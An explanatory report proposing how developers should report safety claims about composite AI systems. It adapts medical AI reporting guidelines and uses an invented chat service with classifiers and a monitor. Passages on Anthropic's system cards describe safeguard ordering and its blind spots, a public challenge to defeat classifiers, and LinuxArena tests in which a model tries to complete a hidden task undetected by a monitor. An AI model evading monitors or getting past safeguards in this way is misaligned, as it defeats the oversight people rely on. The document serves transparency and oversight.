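# Reporting standards for safety claims about composite AI systems

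## Composite AI systems, safety claims and reporting guidelines

A composite AI system is a product in which two or more models or filters jointly determine what the user receives or what action the product takes. Many developers now build products this way, combining a main model with filters, search tools and sometimes other models. When they release such a product, they often publish a model report (or system card) with test results and the safety reasoning for the release. Customers and regulators read the report to find out whether the whole product is safe, but much of its evidence may concern only individual parts.

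When investigators began running clinical trials of AI tools in medicine, critics complained that the published reports left out details readers needed to judge the results. Since 2020, medical researchers have responded with reporting guidelines for AI studies, which are checklists of what a study report must state. These guidelines are the closest worked-out precedent for a standard on safety claims about composite systems.

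### The parts of a composite system

A component is one model, classifier, prompt, retrieval source, tool or rule within a composite system. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as allowed and blocked. A prompt is the text that a model receives, including any standing instructions from the developer. A retrieval source is a collection of documents that the system searches for material to add to the prompt. Safeguards, or guardrails, are components meant to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Safeguards also include procedures, such as staff review of suspicious accounts.

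*The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a related term, "compound AI systems", to mean a generative model (one that produces text, images or other content) that draws on outside datasets or tools. A composite system does not need any such tool and can consist of only a model and one filter.

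A hypothetical chat service has four components: an input classifier, a main model, an output classifier and an offline monitor. The input classifier checks each user message first. If it blocks the message, the user sees a standard refusal and the main model never receives the message. Otherwise, the main model, a large language model, generates a reply, which the output classifier then checks. The user sees the reply if it is allowed and the standard refusal if it is blocked. The offline monitor later checks stored conversations and flags suspicious ones for staff, who can suspend an account or have a classifier retrained.

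The monitor cannot withdraw a reply that a user has already read, but it is still part of the system because it affects what the service does with that user next. The two classifiers act before the user reads a reply, and each can fail in two ways. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks. A developer can usually lower one rate by accepting an increase in the other.

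### What a safety claim has to name

A safety claim is a statement that a named system, used in stated conditions, keeps a stated harm below a stated level. For example, a claim about the chat service might be that the June release, with all four components switched on and open to the public through its website, gives users workable instructions for making a nerve agent in fewer than a stated number of conversations per million.

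Nobody can check a safety claim that omits the release, the conditions, the harm or the level. If the claim does not name the release, the developer can replace the main model and keep repeating the claim. If it leaves out the conditions, a business customer who reaches the main model through a programming interface may assume that the output classifier runs there too, when it may not. The harm needs a definition that a grader, the person or model that decides whether a test response counts as a failure, can apply. Two graders with different notions of "workable" will get different failure rates from the same replies. The level needs a denominator, because a rate per message and a rate per conversation can differ widely. Neither rate measures how often a determined attacker succeeds after repeated attempts.

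If the developer reports an excellent miss rate for the input classifier, that only partly supports the claim. The classifier sorts messages and never receives replies, so its score doesn't show how often a harmless-looking message draws a harmful answer, or what happens to the harmful messages that get through. The main model may refuse them, or the output classifier may catch the reply. But if the developer trained both classifiers on similar examples, a disguise that defeats the first has a good chance of defeating the second, so the second adds less protection than its test score suggests.

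Tests of the main model by itself have the same limitation. Developers sometimes distinguish pre-mitigation results, for the model without its safeguards, from post-mitigation results, for the system with them. A product can be safe despite a bad pre-mitigation result, because its safeguards may block the model's harmful outputs. A good pre-mitigation result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems if the product adds instructions or retrieved documents that were absent from the test, since either can change how the model responds. Component results are evidence for a safety claim, but the claim also needs an argument connecting them to the whole system.

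The same gap between a part and the whole exists in hospitals. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out that a deployed model can keep its technical performance while patients stop benefiting, for instance because clinicians have changed their routines and no longer act on its alerts. The model's accuracy can also drift while care does not get worse, because clinicians override the predictions they distrust. Fosset and colleagues reason from how hospitals work and give no measurements, but their reasoning is sound and applies to any product whose effect depends on several parts acting in sequence.

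### What a reporting guideline does

Most guidelines for medical trials derive from CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. It covers randomised trials, in which investigators assign participants to treatments by chance, and has had editions in 1996, 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current edition as a minimum set of 30 items. It opens with a remark by the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Authors may put the information anywhere in the article, in the journal's preferred format, as long as readers can find it.

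Hopewell and colleagues state that CONSORT contains no recommendations for designing, conducting or analysing a trial. It is a standard for reporting, not a rule of conduct. The same is true of CONSORT-AI, the extension for trials of AI tools. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a supplement to the 2010 edition. One of its items concerns performance errors, meaning cases in which the system fails, by the investigators' own definition, to perform as expected. Investigators can satisfy the item by reporting an analysis of such errors or by explaining why they did none. A trial can therefore meet every item and still be poor, though readers will be able to see its weaknesses. In practice, the guidelines still have some influence on conduct. An investigator who knows that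 she will have to explain a missing analysis has a reason to carry one out, and Hopewell and colleagues expect the checklist to help people plan their trials.

Unlike a reporting guideline, a risk-of-bias tool is for readers of a study, who use it to judge whether the methods are likely to have distorted the result. PROBAST+AI (2025) does this for prediction models, with questions about the choice of participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Fosset and colleagues class it as a tool for quality assessment, whereas *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a list of 27 reporting guidelines. The first classification is more accurate, since the tool exists to judge studies. Confusing the two kinds of tool matters because researchers also calculate adherence, the share of applicable checklist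 items that a report satisfies under a stated scoring rule. A thorough report of a study with poor methods can have high adherence, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to judge the quality of a study's methods.

Regulation has the force of law, unlike reporting guidelines such as CONSORT. The US Food and Drug Administration decides which medical devices may be sold. Fosset and colleagues describe how it now expects manufacturers of AI devices to keep monitoring them once they are on the market, and lets manufacturers agree planned updates with the agency in advance. CONSORT relies on journals, which can ask authors to submit a completed checklist with the manuscript. Journals have no such leverage over a company that posts a model report on its own website.

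### How experts wrote CONSORT-AI

In May 2019, Liu and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, and found 316 trials of AI interventions. Of these, 62 were complete and seven had published results. The team checked the available reports for issues specific to AI, added findings from an earlier review of deep learning in medical imaging, and consulted the project's steering group and 19 other experts. They compiled a list of 29 candidate items from these sources.

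Liu and colleagues then ran a Delphi survey, which collects a panel's opinions over several rounds to seek agreement. They invited 169 experts in September 2019; 103 answered the first round and 91 the second. The panel included clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, journal editors, regulators, company representatives and patients. Each member rated every item from 1 to 9, with 7 and above meaning "important and critical". Panel members also proposed 12 items, bringing the total to 41, which went forward to a two-day meeting at the University of Birmingham in January 2020.

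At the meeting, 31 people from the survey panel discussed the items one by one and voted anonymously on each. The steering group had already set the threshold for inclusion at 80%. An item on how investigators handled poor-quality or unavailable input data got 77%, which is 24 votes if all 31 voted, one short of the threshold. After a long discussion, the group reworded the item, agreed unanimously to vote again, and passed it with 97%. The size of the change suggests that people had disagreed more about the wording than about whether the information was needed.

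Another 34 people then tested the draft checklist, and the team changed only its wording in response. The final checklist has 14 items, some of which combine earlier proposals, and more than half of the 41 proposals were dropped. The same survey and meeting also produced SPIRIT-AI, the companion guideline for trial protocols, which are the plans investigators write before a trial begins. In *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) report that 26 of the candidate items applied to protocols and that the final version has 15 items.

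A procedure like this establishes what a broad group of informed people think readers need, but not whether they foresaw the right things, and Liu and colleagues concede that they often had no finished trial to argue from. Most medical AI at the time detected disease, made diagnoses or sorted patients by urgency. Participants at the meeting excluded systems that keep learning after release because they saw no tangible examples in health care yet. The checklist therefore suits the AI of 2019, which was typically a single trained algorithm that took in a scan or a record and returned a result. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, observe that a generative AI intervention today is frequently "an assembly of components", whereas the CONSORT-AI item on versions is written for a single algorithm.

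Some groups used a different consensus threshold from Liu and colleagues, or none. For *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) used 54 panellists and a threshold of 75%. All 39 draft items met it in the first round and all 13 new or revised items met it in the second, so the voting removed nothing. Mese and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that two thirds of the contributors worked on AI in radiology and that no outside users piloted the checklist. For CONSORT 2025, Hopewell and colleagues surveyed 317 people in the first round and later held a consensus meeting with no formal threshold. Guidelines described as consensus guidelines can therefore differ considerably in how strictly their items were filtered.

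### Which guideline covers which study

Different medical guidelines cover different types of study. The table lists nine of these guidelines. The descriptions of DECIDE-AI, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI follow Fosset and colleagues, and the description of CHART follows Mese and colleagues. The description of TRIPOD-LLM follows *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025). MI-CLAIM-GEN is a checklist by Miao and colleagues. The last row mentions foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks.

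| Guideline | Year | Type of study |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | Protocol for a trial of an AI intervention |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Completed randomised trial of an AI intervention |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early pilot of a clinical AI system |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Development or validation of a prediction model |
| MI-CLAIM-GEN | 2024 | Clinical study of a generative model |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Accuracy of an AI-based diagnostic test |
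| TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | Development, tuning, prompting or evaluation of a language model in health care |
| CHART | 2025 | Evaluation of health advice from chatbots |
| REFINE | 2026 | Medical research with foundation or language models |

The guidelines in the lower half of the table overlap considerably. Gallifant and colleagues try to limit this with a modular checklist, in which 32 of the 50 subitems apply to every study and the other 18 only to certain designs or tasks. Mese and colleagues expect authors to combine guidelines, so that a randomised trial of a language model would follow CONSORT-AI for the trial and REFINE for the model. There are many narrower guidelines besides these nine. *AI in Healthcare*, which summarises a systematic review of 26 guidelines, reports that 12 apply to a single medical field and that 20 address preclinical or translational research, leaving few for the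 prospective testing of AI in patients.

If the invented chat service gave health advice, a test of how well its input classifier recognises messages about medical emergencies would resemble a diagnostic accuracy study and fall under STARD-AI. Tests of the main model's answers would come under CHART or TRIPOD-LLM, a first pilot in a clinic under DECIDE-AI, and a randomised trial of the whole service under CONSORT-AI, with REFINE alongside. Each report could be complete by its own checklist and still leave readers to work out whether all of them concerned the same release with the same components switched on. A safety claim is about a product and usually rests on several studies, but each guideline in the table governs the report of a single study.

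### CONSORT-AI after CONSORT 2025

CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 edition of CONSORT, which Hopewell and colleagues say nobody should use now. They plan to work with the leaders of the various extensions to align the extensions with the 2025 text, and they recommend using the existing versions until then. Some of the mismatches are only in item numbering. The item on the intervention, to which CONSORT-AI attaches six of its additions, moved from number 5 to number 13, and the results on harms moved from 19 to 27. SPIRIT-AI is in the same position, since the *SPIRIT 2025 statement* supersedes the 2013 edition that it extends.

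Investigators who run a trial of an AI system still work from the 2020 text, and there is no public sign of a revision. The EQUATOR Network, an international body that promotes complete reporting of health research, keeps a register of guidelines in preparation. In April 2026, that register, *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials*, had no entry for a new CONSORT-AI. This is weak evidence because the register is slow to update. The same page still listed the general CONSORT update as unfinished a year after its publication. In October 2026, however, Ko and colleagues proposed an extension of CONSORT-AI for generative AI and noted that it would first need its own structured consensus process, which also suggests that no revision is under way. Other fields already use the new edition. The *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of dog-assisted interventions*, from May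 2026, builds on both 2025 statements.

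## Describing the system and its component models

Readers can apply a test result to a product only if they know which system the investigators tested. The medical guidelines cover this well when the system is a single model. They contain much less about systems with several components, and a developer who follows them fully could still leave most of a product's safeguards out of the description.

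### Version, setting and output in CONSORT-AI

Item 5(i) of CONSORT-AI covers the version of the algorithm. Besides the version number, Liu and colleagues expect authors to report whether the trial used the same version as the earlier studies that justified it, whether the version changed during the trial, and what changed and why. If the earlier studies tested version 1 and the trial used version 2, the earlier accuracy figures may no longer hold. If the version changed halfway through, the trial's result is an average over two products and may be wrong for both. Authors should also give a regulatory reference where one exists, such as a unique device identifier, which must be new for each updated version of a device.

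Item 4b covers how the system was integrated into the trial setting. Authors describe what each site needed to run the system, such as devices from a particular manufacturer, special computing hardware or a connection to a cloud service. They also describe any changes to the algorithm at individual sites, such as fine-tuning (further training) on local data, which gives each site that does it a different model under the same name.

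Under item 5(v), authors state what the system produces, such as a diagnosis, a probability, an alarm or a direct action like changing a drug infusion. Item 5(vi) covers how people used that output. Liu and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the likelihood of skin cancer as a percentage. The report should explain who interprets the percentage, what training they had, and the threshold for action, such as removing the lesion when the probability is above 80%. It should also describe any way in which clinicians' decisions differed from the process set out in the protocol. Many safeguard classifiers also produce a score that leads to a block above some threshold. A classifier's miss rate and false-positive rate change with the threshold, so its test results mean little unless the threshold is known.

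For item 25, authors state whether and how other people can obtain the system or its code, and under what restrictions. They can satisfy the item by stating that nobody else can obtain either, so readers at least know that no outsider could repeat the test.

These items suit a single algorithm, so a trial report on the invented chat service could satisfy item 5(i) by giving the product's release number, without identifying the input classifier in use. Liu and colleagues warn in their discussion that even small or unintentional software changes could seriously affect safety after deployment, and they want developers to document such changes by version. But the checklist has no way to record which part of a product changed.

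### Prompts and settings in TRIPOD-LLM

A language model's answers depend on details that a scan-reading algorithm does not have, such as the wording of the prompt. Items 6a to 6d of TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant and colleagues, cover these details. Item 6a calls for the model's name, version and last date of training. Item 6b covers how its developers built it, including its architecture, fine-tuning and alignment (training towards goals such as honesty and harmlessness). Item 6c covers the prompts and the settings for generating text, including the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Item 6d calls for the output both before and after any processing.

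Of these four, item 6d comes closest to covering a safeguard. When an output classifier replaces a reply with a standard refusal, it processes the model's output, so an author could reasonably report both the original reply and what the user saw under this item. But the item mentions only probabilities, classifications and unstructured text, and an author who didn't think of the filter as processing would probably leave it out. Item 6e covers how investigators chose their thresholds, but applies only to studies of classification or outcome forecasting.

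TRIPOD-LLM's division into modules leaves a small gap. Items 6a and 6d apply to every study, while item 6b applies only to studies that develop a model or a new method. Item 6c applies to those studies and to evaluations of existing models, but not to evaluations in healthcare settings, which are a separate category. A study of a language model used in a clinic could therefore omit the temperature and similar settings, unless the investigators place it in both evaluation categories, which Gallifant and colleagues allow. Prompts are less affected, because item 9a asks every study that used prompts to explain how they were designed. The omission is still odd, because the live product's settings matter most in a clinic.

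Two further items deal with change over time. Under item 7c, investigators should report the date on which they ran a closed-source model, meaning one that outsiders can use but not inspect, because the supplier can alter such a model without changing its name. Under item 18, they should report results after any update to the model. Gallifant and colleagues also want authors to document whether the model was frozen or kept changing while they collected data.

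### Outside suppliers and labelling models

Many developers build on a model that another company trained, so they can't describe its training from their own knowledge. Under a note to the TRIPOD-LLM checklist, authors who use an existing model should cite whatever reportable information the original developer has published, or state that it is not available. If the chat service's developer had bought its main model, it would cite the supplier's model report for the training method and state which details the supplier had not published. Readers could then tell whether the supplier never published a missing detail or the author forgot to include it.

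Relying on a supplier's disclosure has two weaknesses. A developer can satisfy the TRIPOD-LLM note by writing "not available", so one who chooses a secretive supplier complies as easily as one who chooses an open supplier. The supplier's document may also describe a different configuration from the one the customer uses. For example, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the safety instructions in the prompt on Anthropic's own chat site, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company that builds on the same model with its own instructions cannot count on that improvement. A citation to a supplier's results should therefore name the configuration the supplier tested, which the note does not require.

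Item 8c extends disclosure to models that may not be in the product. Authors describe the background of the people who annotated the data, meaning those who attached labels such as "harmful" or "harmless" to examples, or the characteristics of any models involved. Suppose the chat service's developer used the main model to label the training examples for both classifiers. If the main model did not recognise some kind of harm, it would label those examples harmless, and both classifiers would learn to miss the same harm. An author who followed item 8c would mention the labelling model but would not have to say whether it is related to anything in the product, which readers of a safety claim would need to know.

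### Guidelines that recognise more than one component

In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (CHART), Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish the chatbot from the model inside it. They define the chatbot as the program through which people use the model, and ask for the name, version and date of release or last update of both. Most of the 137 earlier studies they had reviewed gave too little information to identify the model or the chatbot. Researchers must also report how they accessed the model, and the date, city and country of their queries. These details help when a product behaves differently across places or interfaces.

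CHART is weaker on the components between the user and the model. Huo and colleagues classify a model that uses retrieval as a "tuned model", meaning a base model with altered behaviour. Authors who follow CHART then describe the data and parameters that altered the behaviour, but CHART has no separate entry for the document collection and its version. None of the 39 subitems mentions filters.

MI-CLAIM-GEN has the item closest to a component inventory. Miao and colleagues ask authors to detail the base models, embedding models, retrieval models "and other auxiliary models or tools" in an application. An embedding model converts text into numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. In their commentary, they also ask which of these resources are fixed and which are specific to the patients or use in question. They also ask for exact software package versions, because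 different versions can produce different results. An input classifier would count as an auxiliary model, although the item does not mention safeguards.

A list of components still leaves a lot unexplained. Miao and colleagues' example model card describes Sepsis-GPT, a fictional product that helps emergency physicians diagnose and manage sepsis. The card lists the underlying language model and three external tools: a set of diagnostic criteria, a severity score calculator and an antibiotic recommendation engine. It does not give the tools' versions, explain what the physician sees if the language model and the antibiotic engine disagree, or state whether the tools were active when the developers measured the product's performance.

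REFINE has 44 items, and several concern components other than the model, including any external tools it used while answering and any filters that rejected outputs before the investigators chose a final one. The item on safety monitoring gives automated safety filters as an example, which none of the other checklists does. Under this item, authors describe the monitoring procedure but need not report a filter's version, threshold or position in the sequence.

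The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, has written guidance on agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps using other software. CHAI's *Agentic AI* explicitly covers systems made up of several agents. For agents that support clinical decisions, it emphasises standard ways of passing a patient's information between AI components. The guidance is for testing products. CHAI's *Responsible AI Content documentation* instructs developers to consult it when they fill in a separate document, the Applied Model Card.

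CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a metric for several agents working together, the share of intermediate milestones they reach, but recommends no pass mark. CHAI has also mapped its metrics by type of action. The PDF version of that map, *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework*, reports 32 gaps in coverage overall and has no metrics under "Context & Hand-off". CHAI has identified this gap but not yet filled it, and it matters a great deal for composite systems because hand-offs are the points where one component relies on what another has passed to it.

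### An inventory for composite systems

None of these documents calls for a full description of how several models and filters work together. The proposed inventory below uses existing items where they help and adds to them where needed. "Implied" means that an author could reasonably give the information under an existing item but could comply without it.

| Inventory field | Closest existing items | Status in the guidelines |
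|---|---|---|
| Version of each component | CONSORT-AI 5(i), TRIPOD-LLM 6a, MI-CLAIM-GEN's item on components | Required for the main model, implied for the rest |
| Supplier of each component | REFINE's item on model identity, TRIPOD-LLM's note on existing models | Required for the main model, implied for the rest |
| Order of the components | None | Missing |
| Thresholds | CONSORT-AI 5(vi), TRIPOD-LLM 6e | Required for some clinical outputs, implied for safeguards |
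| What happens after a flag | CONSORT-AI 5(vi), TRIPOD-LLM 6d | Implied |
| Exempted users | CONSORT-AI 25 | Missing, since the item covers access to the system but not exemption from its safeguards |
| Changes that void earlier results | CONSORT-AI 5(i), TRIPOD-LLM 18 | Changes required, their effect on earlier results missing |

The next table fills in the first six fields for the chat service's June release. All the entries are invented.

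| | Input classifier | Main model | Output classifier | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The developer | Outside company | The developer | Outside company |
| Version | 3.2 | Snapshot of 14 May, with standing instructions 12 | 2.0 | Snapshot of 2 March, with monitoring prompt 7 |
| Order | First, on every user message | Second, on allowed messages | Third, on every reply | Last, on stored conversations each night |
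| Threshold | Blocks at a score of 0.7 | None | Blocks at a score of 0.5 | Flags at a score of 0.3 |
| After a flag | User sees the standard refusal and the main model receives nothing | Not applicable, though the model may itself refuse | Standard refusal replaces the reply | Staff review within two working days and may suspend the account |
| Exempted users | Twelve vetted toxicology laboratories | None | The same twelve laboratories | None |

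The row on exempted users changes what the safety claim covers. Messages from the twelve laboratories go straight to the main model, and its replies go straight back. These laboratories therefore use a different composite system, consisting of only the main model and the monitor. A claim about the public website does not cover them, so the developer would need to make a separate claim for them or state that it makes none.

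Each classifier has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.7 on one is not comparable to 0.5 on another. Readers therefore need the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use. A developer who fears that exact thresholds would help attackers could instead publish a label for each setting, such as "setting C", and change the label whenever the threshold changes. Readers would then know whether the test and the live product used the same setting.

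The developer of an agent may be unable to give a fixed order of steps, because the agent chooses them as it runs. CHAI recommends comparing such a system's plans with expert review or with a set of acceptable plans. An inventory could likewise record the permitted sequences, along with any step that must come before another, such as human approval before a prescription.

The whole inventory should have one identifier that changes whenever any entry changes, much as an updated medical device needs a new device identifier. Test results could then cite that identifier. Without it, a developer could describe the components accurately in one document and report results from a slightly different set in another.

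### When a change voids earlier results

Filling in the last field of the inventory requires working out which results depend on which components. A test of one component stops being reliable if that component changes, or if a change elsewhere gives the component inputs that the test did not represent. A result for the whole service stops being reliable after any change that could alter what users receive.

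If the chat service's developer replaces the main model, the input classifier's miss rate on a fixed set of test messages still holds, because that classifier runs before the main model. The output classifier's miss rate may no longer hold, because the developer measured it on the old model's replies and the new model may put harmful information in a form the classifier has never processed. The developer also needs to repeat every test of the whole service.

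Raising the input classifier's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the classifier's error rates and lets messages with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 reach the main model. Earlier tests of the main model remain useful only if they included such messages. Retraining the offline monitor does not affect the tests of individual replies, but it undermines any claim about how quickly staff find and suspend abusive accounts. Adding a thirteenth laboratory to the exempt list does not invalidate any test results, but it reduces the share of users whom the public claim covers.

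An unannounced change by an outside supplier is harder to handle. Miao and colleagues caution that a closed model may change without warning and recommend continuous monitoring. The developer could buy a dated snapshot that the supplier promises not to alter, or run a short fixed test every day and look for sudden shifts in the results. The inventory should state which of these the developer relies on. Without either, nobody can tell when the published results stopped applying.

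The version of a monitor affects how readers should interpret a result, as one test reported by Anthropic shows. In LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring model detecting it. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in up to 15% of attempts against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos 5.1 faced a monitor based on the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended thinking and 13.9% with it. A reader who saw only 15% and 13.9% might conclude that the new model was slightly less able to evade detection. Anthropic reports that the new model performed 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as its predecessor on LinuxArena, and that the stronger monitor offsets part of the increase.

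### Anthropic's description of its cyber safeguards

The same system card describes live safeguards, which readers can compare with the inventory. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to vetted individuals and organisations with some of those safeguards relaxed.

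The order of the cyber safeguards is clear. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything it flags as cyber related. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account. Because the classifier receives only what the probe passes on, it cannot catch misuse that the probe misses. A reader who knew the classifier's miss rate but not the order would overestimate the protection.

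Anthropic says that after a flag, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the request instead on most interfaces. Fable therefore contains a second complete model, and any claim about its cyber safety is partly a claim about Opus 4.8, whose test results are in a different system card. Because Anthropic says only "on most interfaces," a business customer has to find out what happens on the interface it uses.

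Anthropic also relies on the fallback for one of its main conclusions, that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, so Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them. Anthropic reports cyber capability results only for Mythos, with the safeguards off. The conclusion is sound for requests like those in the tests. But if a disguised request gets past the safeguards, the newer and more capable model answers it, so the conclusion also depends on how hard the safeguards are to evade. Anthropic tested that separately and judges that evading them is extremely difficult but possible.

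The description of the cyber safeguards identifies the main model and the fallback model precisely, but omits the versions of the probe and the classifier and the scores at which they act. If the classifier later changed, an outsider could not tell from the description whether the published tests still apply.

Anthropic names the programmes through which vetted customers get relaxed safeguards. The life sciences programme already included Mythos 5.1 when the card came out, and the cybersecurity programme was due to include it soon. Mythos also powers Claude Security, a product that scans software for weaknesses and is open to all Claude Enterprise customers. The card describes Mythos's safeguards inconsistently. The summary says it has "more permissive safeguards" in high-risk fields, while the section on evaluations says it "has no safeguards". A model with relaxed safeguards and a model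 with none are different systems, and a list of the safeguards active for each group of customers would show which one vetted customers receive.

A year earlier, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described a similar arrangement, with classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time, more powerful classifiers that work offline, and manually vetted users who are exempt from the real-time checks. In a public challenge to defeat the safeguards, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four of them managed all eight. Anthropic states that these were not the classifiers it went on to deploy. The deployed ones were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might be less robust as a result. This is the comparison that CONSORT-AI item 5(i) recommends between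 the tested version and earlier ones, applied to a safeguard instead of a main model.

Such descriptions can go out of date quickly. In 2025, Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of discovering a weakness. In June 2026, it published the *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two days later, it added a note that it had changed how the safeguards concerning the development of advanced language models behaved and had revised the descriptions throughout the card. Customers who read the card on 10 June would have seen different safeguards described from those who read it on 12 June, although the models had the same names.

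## Reporting the data behind each component

Even a complete and current inventory leaves out the data that the developer used to build and test each component. A classifier can score well on one set of messages and badly on another, so readers need to know where the messages came from.

Developers train a component on one set of examples, tune it on another, and test it (or the whole system) on a third. Tuning means choosing settings after training, such as a classifier's threshold or the wording of a prompt. For the chat service's input classifier, the developer might train on 50,000 labelled messages, try several thresholds on 5,000 others and choose 0.7, then measure the miss rate on 2,000 more. The miss rate is trustworthy only if those 2,000 messages did not influence the training or the threshold. If the developer chose 0.7 because it gave the best score on the test messages, the classifier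 will probably do worse on new ones.

A component can have tuning data even if the developer never trained it. If the developer chose the offline monitor's prompt by comparing several versions on a set of stored conversations, those conversations are tuning data, and testing the monitor on them would overstate its performance.

### Input data in CONSORT-AI

CONSORT-AI has no item on training data, but four of its items concern the data that the AI system receives during the trial. Under item 4a(ii), authors state any minimum requirements for the input, such as image resolution, and explain who checked the input, when and how. Liu and colleagues give the example of a participant who qualifies for the trial because they can lie flat for a CT scan, but whose scan is too poor for the system to use. The trial report should list this as an exclusion because of the input data. Otherwise, readers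 could assume that the system's accuracy on good scans applies to all patients.

Item 5(ii) covers how investigators acquired, selected and pre-processed the input data. Under item 5(iii), authors report how much input data was missing, how they identified and handled missing or poor data, and how this affected patients' care. An electrocardiogram spoiled by movement is an example of poor data. Poor data can also affect the control group, for instance when a radiologist has to read a blurred scan. In that case, authors report the same information for the control group.

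Item 5(iv) covers what people do in handling the input and the expertise they need. For example, a clinician may select the region of a tissue slide for the system to analyse. Liu and colleagues warn that without these details, it may be unclear after an error whether the person departed from the instructions or the system failed.

### Training, tuning and test data in TRIPOD-LLM

TRIPOD-LLM goes further, and its main items on data apply to every type of study. Under item 5a, authors describe the sources of the training, tuning and evaluation data separately and explain why they used them. They may answer "unknown", which helps a developer who has bought its main model. It is unclear whether "tuning" includes examples used only to set a threshold. Item 5b covers the make-up of each dataset, including its languages and countries of origin.

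Under item 5c, authors give the dates of the oldest and newest text in the development data and in the evaluation data. Gallifant and colleagues want these dates partly because of data leakage, which they define as using test data in training or fine-tuning. A test question written after the newest training text cannot have been in the training data.

Item 5d covers pre-processing and quality checks. Item 5e covers missing data and imbalance, meaning that one category far outnumbers another. Live traffic to a chat service is extremely imbalanced, while test sets often are not. Suppose one live message in 10,000 is harmful, and the input classifier blocks 95% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones. About 99% of the messages it blocks in live traffic would be harmless, whereas on a test set with equal numbers of each, about 99% would be harmful.

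For items 8a and 8b, authors provide the labelling instructions that annotators followed, with examples, and report how many annotators there were, what proportion of the data more than one of them labelled, and how well they agreed. For item 9b, authors report the data they used to develop prompts, which would include the monitor's stored conversations.

### Text that users write during a trial

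Ko and colleagues argue that the CONSORT-AI items on input eligibility, acquisition and quality suit data that exist before a trial begins, such as scans and signals. In 73 of the 74 trial reports they reviewed, a language model instead received text that people wrote during the trial. Investigators can reject an image below a set resolution, but they have no comparable measure for a vague question or one that omits a symptom. Ko and colleagues also cite research in which models' accuracy varied by 8% to 50% with the phrasing of a query, and by 5% to 18% with the order of the same information.

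The contrast between data collected before a trial and data collected during it is less sharp than this suggests. Liu and colleagues' explanation of item 4a(ii) allows for input that investigators acquire after randomisation, with any exclusions then made from the analysis instead of from enrolment. An electrocardiogram recorded halfway through a trial would qualify. Ko and colleagues' stronger point is that the user, not the protocol, determines what the text contains.

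A detail may be missing because investigators ignored a suitable reporting item, because the item does not suit generative AI, or because no item covers the detail. The respective remedies could be better adherence, a rewritten item or a new item.

After correcting for the number of comparisons, Ko and colleagues found that the nine reports citing CONSORT-AI did better than the others on only two items, 5(iv) on human handling and 25 on access. Better adherence is therefore a plausible remedy for item 5(iv). If poor adherence were the whole problem, the nine reports should have done better on all the input items. But a sample of nine can reveal only large differences, so the comparison is weak evidence about the other items.

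Item 5(iii), on poor-quality input, is harder to judge. None of the reports fully satisfied it, but reviews of conventional AI trials also found it among the least reported items, so generative AI cannot be the only cause. Part of the shortfall on item 5(ii) comes from the scoring. If participants could type anything, Ko and colleagues classed the trial as not reporting how input was selected, because the investigators had left the selection to the users. But a report that plainly described this arrangement would have satisfied the item as worded.

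Rewritten CONSORT-AI items would still help. Under Ko and colleagues' version of 4a(ii), authors would state which languages and input lengths the system accepts, which clinical details it needs and what users must not submit, or state that they deliberately set no limits. Under 5(ii), they would describe the interface and the processing behind it, including any filter that acts before the model. Under 5(iii), they would define inadmissible input, such as identifiable patient information, and report how they handled any that was submitted. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the text-generation settings need new items, because CONSORT-AI has none that cover them.

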